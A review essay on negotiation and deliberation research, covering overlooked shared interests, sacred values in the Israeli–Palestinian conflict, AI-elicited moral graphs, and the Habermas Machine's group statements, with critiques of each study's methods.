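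Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found in two studies that most negotiators expect the other side's interests to be directly opposed to their own. A recruit who expects this will assume the employer cares most about holiday, and won't think of making the trade. Many negotiators also failed to notice when both sides wanted the same thing. The two mistakes were unrelated, so a person who avoids one may still make the other.

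Negotiators who learned about the other side's interests early earned more. In a companion paper, Thompson and Hastie analysed what people said as they thought aloud while negotiating, and concluded that a wrong assumption at the start does little harm if negotiators correct it within about five minutes.

The recruit and the employer may settle on the centre, even though both prefer the north to it, if each assumes that the other wants the south. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found that such agreements are pervasive.

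Goodwill doesn't reliably keep negotiators from missing interests they share. *Team negotiation* (Thompson, Peterson and Brodt, 1996) found that teams discovered compatible interests more often than people negotiating alone, but that teams of friends did worse than teams of non-friends. *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (2000) combined 28 studies. In those that recorded how readily negotiators gave way, caring about the other side improved the joint result only when negotiators were reluctant to yield. Someone who is both kind and quick to yield may accept the central office before either side has mentioned the north.

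These experiments are good evidence that people overlook compatible interests. They can't show how often real disputes contain any, because the researchers wrote the lists of points.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), participants set their own priorities. Each of 164 people played an online seller facing a complaint from a buyer, played by a language model, who had received the wrong basketball jersey. The sellers divided 100 points among refusing a refund, getting the buyer's bad review removed, keeping their own review of the buyer, and getting an apology. On average, they gave 39 points to refusing the refund and 30 to removing the buyer's review. The buyer's priorities were fixed, with 57 points for getting the refund and only 14 for keeping that review up. If an average seller gives a refund in exchange for removal of the review,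 the two sides get a combined 87 points on those issues, compared with 53 if the seller refuses the refund and the review stays up.

Some pairs had an untrained human mediator, some had an AI mediator and some had none. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than the human ones and suggested more trade-offs, but the evidence that they helped people reach better deals was weak. In one dispute with a human mediator, the seller offered a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey, and the buyer agreed. The buyer then refused to apologise unless the seller admitted a mistake. The seller said they didn't negotiate with customers like this, and the talks collapsed.

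When participants restated their priorities after a short role-play, their new rankings had an average correlation of only 0.58 with their original ones. If priorities shift this much so quickly, there may be no fixed interests behind a demand for a mediator to uncover.

### When a better offer makes people angrier

Talks in the jersey dispute broke down over an apology that would have cost the buyer no money. In political conflicts, such gestures can matter more than money.

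For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. They asked whether people would ever give up a disputed claim, however much their own side gained. Among the settlers, 46 per cent said the Jewish people could never give up part of the Land of Israel. Over half of the students said the same about Jerusalem and the Palestinian right of return, and about 80 per cent of the refugees said it about the right of return. The researchers call these claims sacred values, which are close to core values.

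Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. These are two of the deals.

| | Settlers | Refugees |
|---|---|---|
| Basic deal | Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to their homes in Israel |
| With money | The United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | The United States and European Union also pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years |
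| With a symbolic concession | Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return | Israel also gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Participants who opposed the concession but hadn't ruled it out regardless of price became less hostile when the deal included money. Those who held the claim sacred became angrier and more supportive of violence. The same happened when the added benefit was peace and prosperity. Atran reports in a Library of Social Science essay (2018) that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

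Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. Among people who held the claim sacred, these concessions roughly halved the odds that a student would feel intense anger and disgust at the deal, and the odds that a refugee would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. Among settlers, they cut the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters. Participants didn't think these deals were any more likely to bring peace, so the concessions probably worked because people cared that the other side was giving up something sacred too.

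This is a problem for moral trade, at least when one side pays in money. A believer offered a fortune to tolerate blasphemy may take offence and become angrier than before.

In the table, the two deals with symbolic concessions are nearly the same deal seen from opposite sides. In both, Israel gives up the West Bank and Palestinians give up the right of return. More hopefully, both groups were less hostile to this deal than to one in which only they gave up something sacred.

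But participants who became less hostile to these compromises did not necessarily accept them. Everyone in the study opposed them to begin with, and a settler who no longer supports violence against a deal may still find the resulting world intolerable. The deals were also hypothetical, and someone who says "never" in a survey might act differently in a real negotiation. Two public figures whom Ginges and colleagues quote did suggest that a gesture could open talks, but each wanted the other side to go first. A Hamas spokesman wanted Israel to apologise for 1948 before negotiating over the right of return, and a retired Israeli general wanted Hamas to recognise a Jewish state before making a deal.

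### Asking for the values behind a slogan

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a language model to look for the values behind people's political positions. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, and asked how a chatbot should reply to difficult messages, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

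GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what they pay attention to when they make such choices. If someone began with "Abortion is murder", it might ask for a story from their own life or about a person they admired. It then summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit. One card might be about encouraging the girl to make her own choice, and another about helping her find people with more life experience. Ninety-seven per cent of participants ended up with a card.

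GPT-4 also wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether each person had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that the new value clarified what had mattered about the old one, or balanced it against something else. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small loop. When participants saw where their own value was in the graph, 89 per cent thought its position was fair.

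People who disagree about abortion produced an impressively orderly graph, but they were answering an easier question than the one that divides them. An opponent and a supporter of legal abortion can both want a chatbot to be kind to a frightened girl and help her find good advice, yet they may still disagree completely about whether the law should let her have the abortion.

The method also removes some conflicts by definition. Klingefjord and colleagues count something as a value only if it guides a person's own meaningful choices, and they think many conflicts are illusory because one side has offered a slogan instead of a value. That may be true of someone repeating a phrase they have hardly thought about. But for someone who believes that abortion kills a child, "Abortion is murder" is the reason for their position, and a card about giving good advice leaves that reason out.

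Finally, GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. Researchers could check for this by showing half the participants a story in which the same change happens in reverse. If most of them also thought that person had become wiser, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than shared values.

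### Statements that a group can endorse

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system that looks for wording a whole group can endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people would reach agreement if they could reason together under ideal conditions. The study had 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom.

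In a typical session, five people privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the top statements. The participants then ranked those statements and criticised the winner, and the system wrote revised versions for another vote.

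Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, though the mediators were amateurs with a cash incentive. The groups also became less divided, as the gap between the percentages of members on the larger and smaller sides of an issue grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides can turn a three–two split into four–one and widen the gap by 40 points, so an average rise of eight is about what we would see if one person joined the majority in one of every five groups.

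The researchers also ran the process with a representative sample of 200 people in the UK. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but views on Brexit didn't change.

Later work has tried to extend the method, and some of it questions the aim. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest that a thousand residents could work in a hundred groups of ten, and the system would combine the groups' statements in stages. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) looks for voting rules that would guarantee minorities some influence in every discussion. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, since people have limited time to read and write. This would save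 effort, but someone who hasn't taken part may feel less bound by the result.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the critic Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the freedom to speak for oneself, which deliberation is supposed to protect. AI facilitators also do not always make a noticeable difference. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), small groups decided how to divide money between charities, and their average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without an AI facilitator.

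### Shared values, vague words or persuasion

People might endorse a group statement because it expresses something they already had in common, because it is too vague to object to, or because the process changed their minds.

A vague statement can win broad support without resolving a disagreement. In an earlier public consultation on how a chatbot should behave, which Klingefjord and colleagues criticise, one widely supported statement was that the AI should always do the right thing. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for practising consensus-building, gives the example of "the wage should be fair", which may be popular but doesn't settle what anyone should earn. Tessler, Evans and colleagues worry that the Habermas Machine would produce similarly bland statements for very large groups, though they think its statements for small groups were informative.

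Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vague statements really do attract more support. They count a statement as ambiguous if readers disagree about what it would allow in particular cases. If a share x of the readers' judgements say that it allows a case, its score for that case is:

ambiguity = 4 × x × (1 − x)

The score is 0 if all the judgements agree, 0.36 if they split 90 to 10, and 1 if they split evenly. A statement's overall score is its average across many cases. Language models wrote the cases and acted as the readers.

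The researchers scored statements for ambiguity from four online consultations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Participants in each had formed two main camps. Ambiguous statements were no more likely than clearer ones to win support from both camps. Among the Habermas Machine's statements, the more ambiguous ones had fewer strong supporters and more lukewarm or neutral readers, but about as many opponents.

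This counts against the idea that vague wording wins people over, though not decisively. The correlation between Dong and colleagues' simulated readers and real ones was only 0.48 on 20 policies about free speech at universities. The scores also only compare statements with one another, so they wouldn't show whether all the Habermas Machine's statements were fairly vague.

The evidence about persuasion is better. When Tessler and colleagues had people read one another's opinions without any group statements, the groups became no less divided, so exposure to other views can't explain the change. People moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. But groups that saw more majority-leaning statements didn't move further in that direction, so the researchers doubt that slanted statements caused the shift. Still, if discussion changes people's minds, it creates agreement that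 wasn't there before. That agreement may be just as valuable if it lasts, but the researchers measured people's views immediately after the sessions.

Persuasion isn't the whole explanation, either. Participants reported no change of view in 60 per cent of discussions, yet in 67 per cent they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own first statement. These figures must overlap, so in at least a quarter of discussions a participant preferred the group's statement without reporting a change of view. Perhaps it put their own view better than they had. Tessler and colleagues mention another possibility, "settled disagreement", in which people may endorse a statement because it describes both sides fairly. They could then agree on a text without agreeing about what it should lead to.

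### Single issues and whole worlds

In all these studies, participants considered one dispute at a time. The 200 people in the representative sample discussed nine questions, including immigration, the minimum wage and climate change, but each question had its own statement. A participant could support a higher minimum wage and rapid cuts in emissions without deciding which to give up if the country couldn't afford both.

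Discussing issues together could make agreement easier, because people can trade a long holiday for an early start only if they negotiate both at once. But it could also reveal that the same few people had given way on every question, and that they could tolerate each result separately, though not all of them together.

Researchers could test this by having a group write one statement covering all nine questions, then asking each member whether they could live in a country that followed it. They would also need to include harder questions. Tessler and colleagues screened theirs to reduce the risk of offensive comments, which was sensible with strangers taking part, but the screening may have excluded the disputes in which people most want something at one another's expense.
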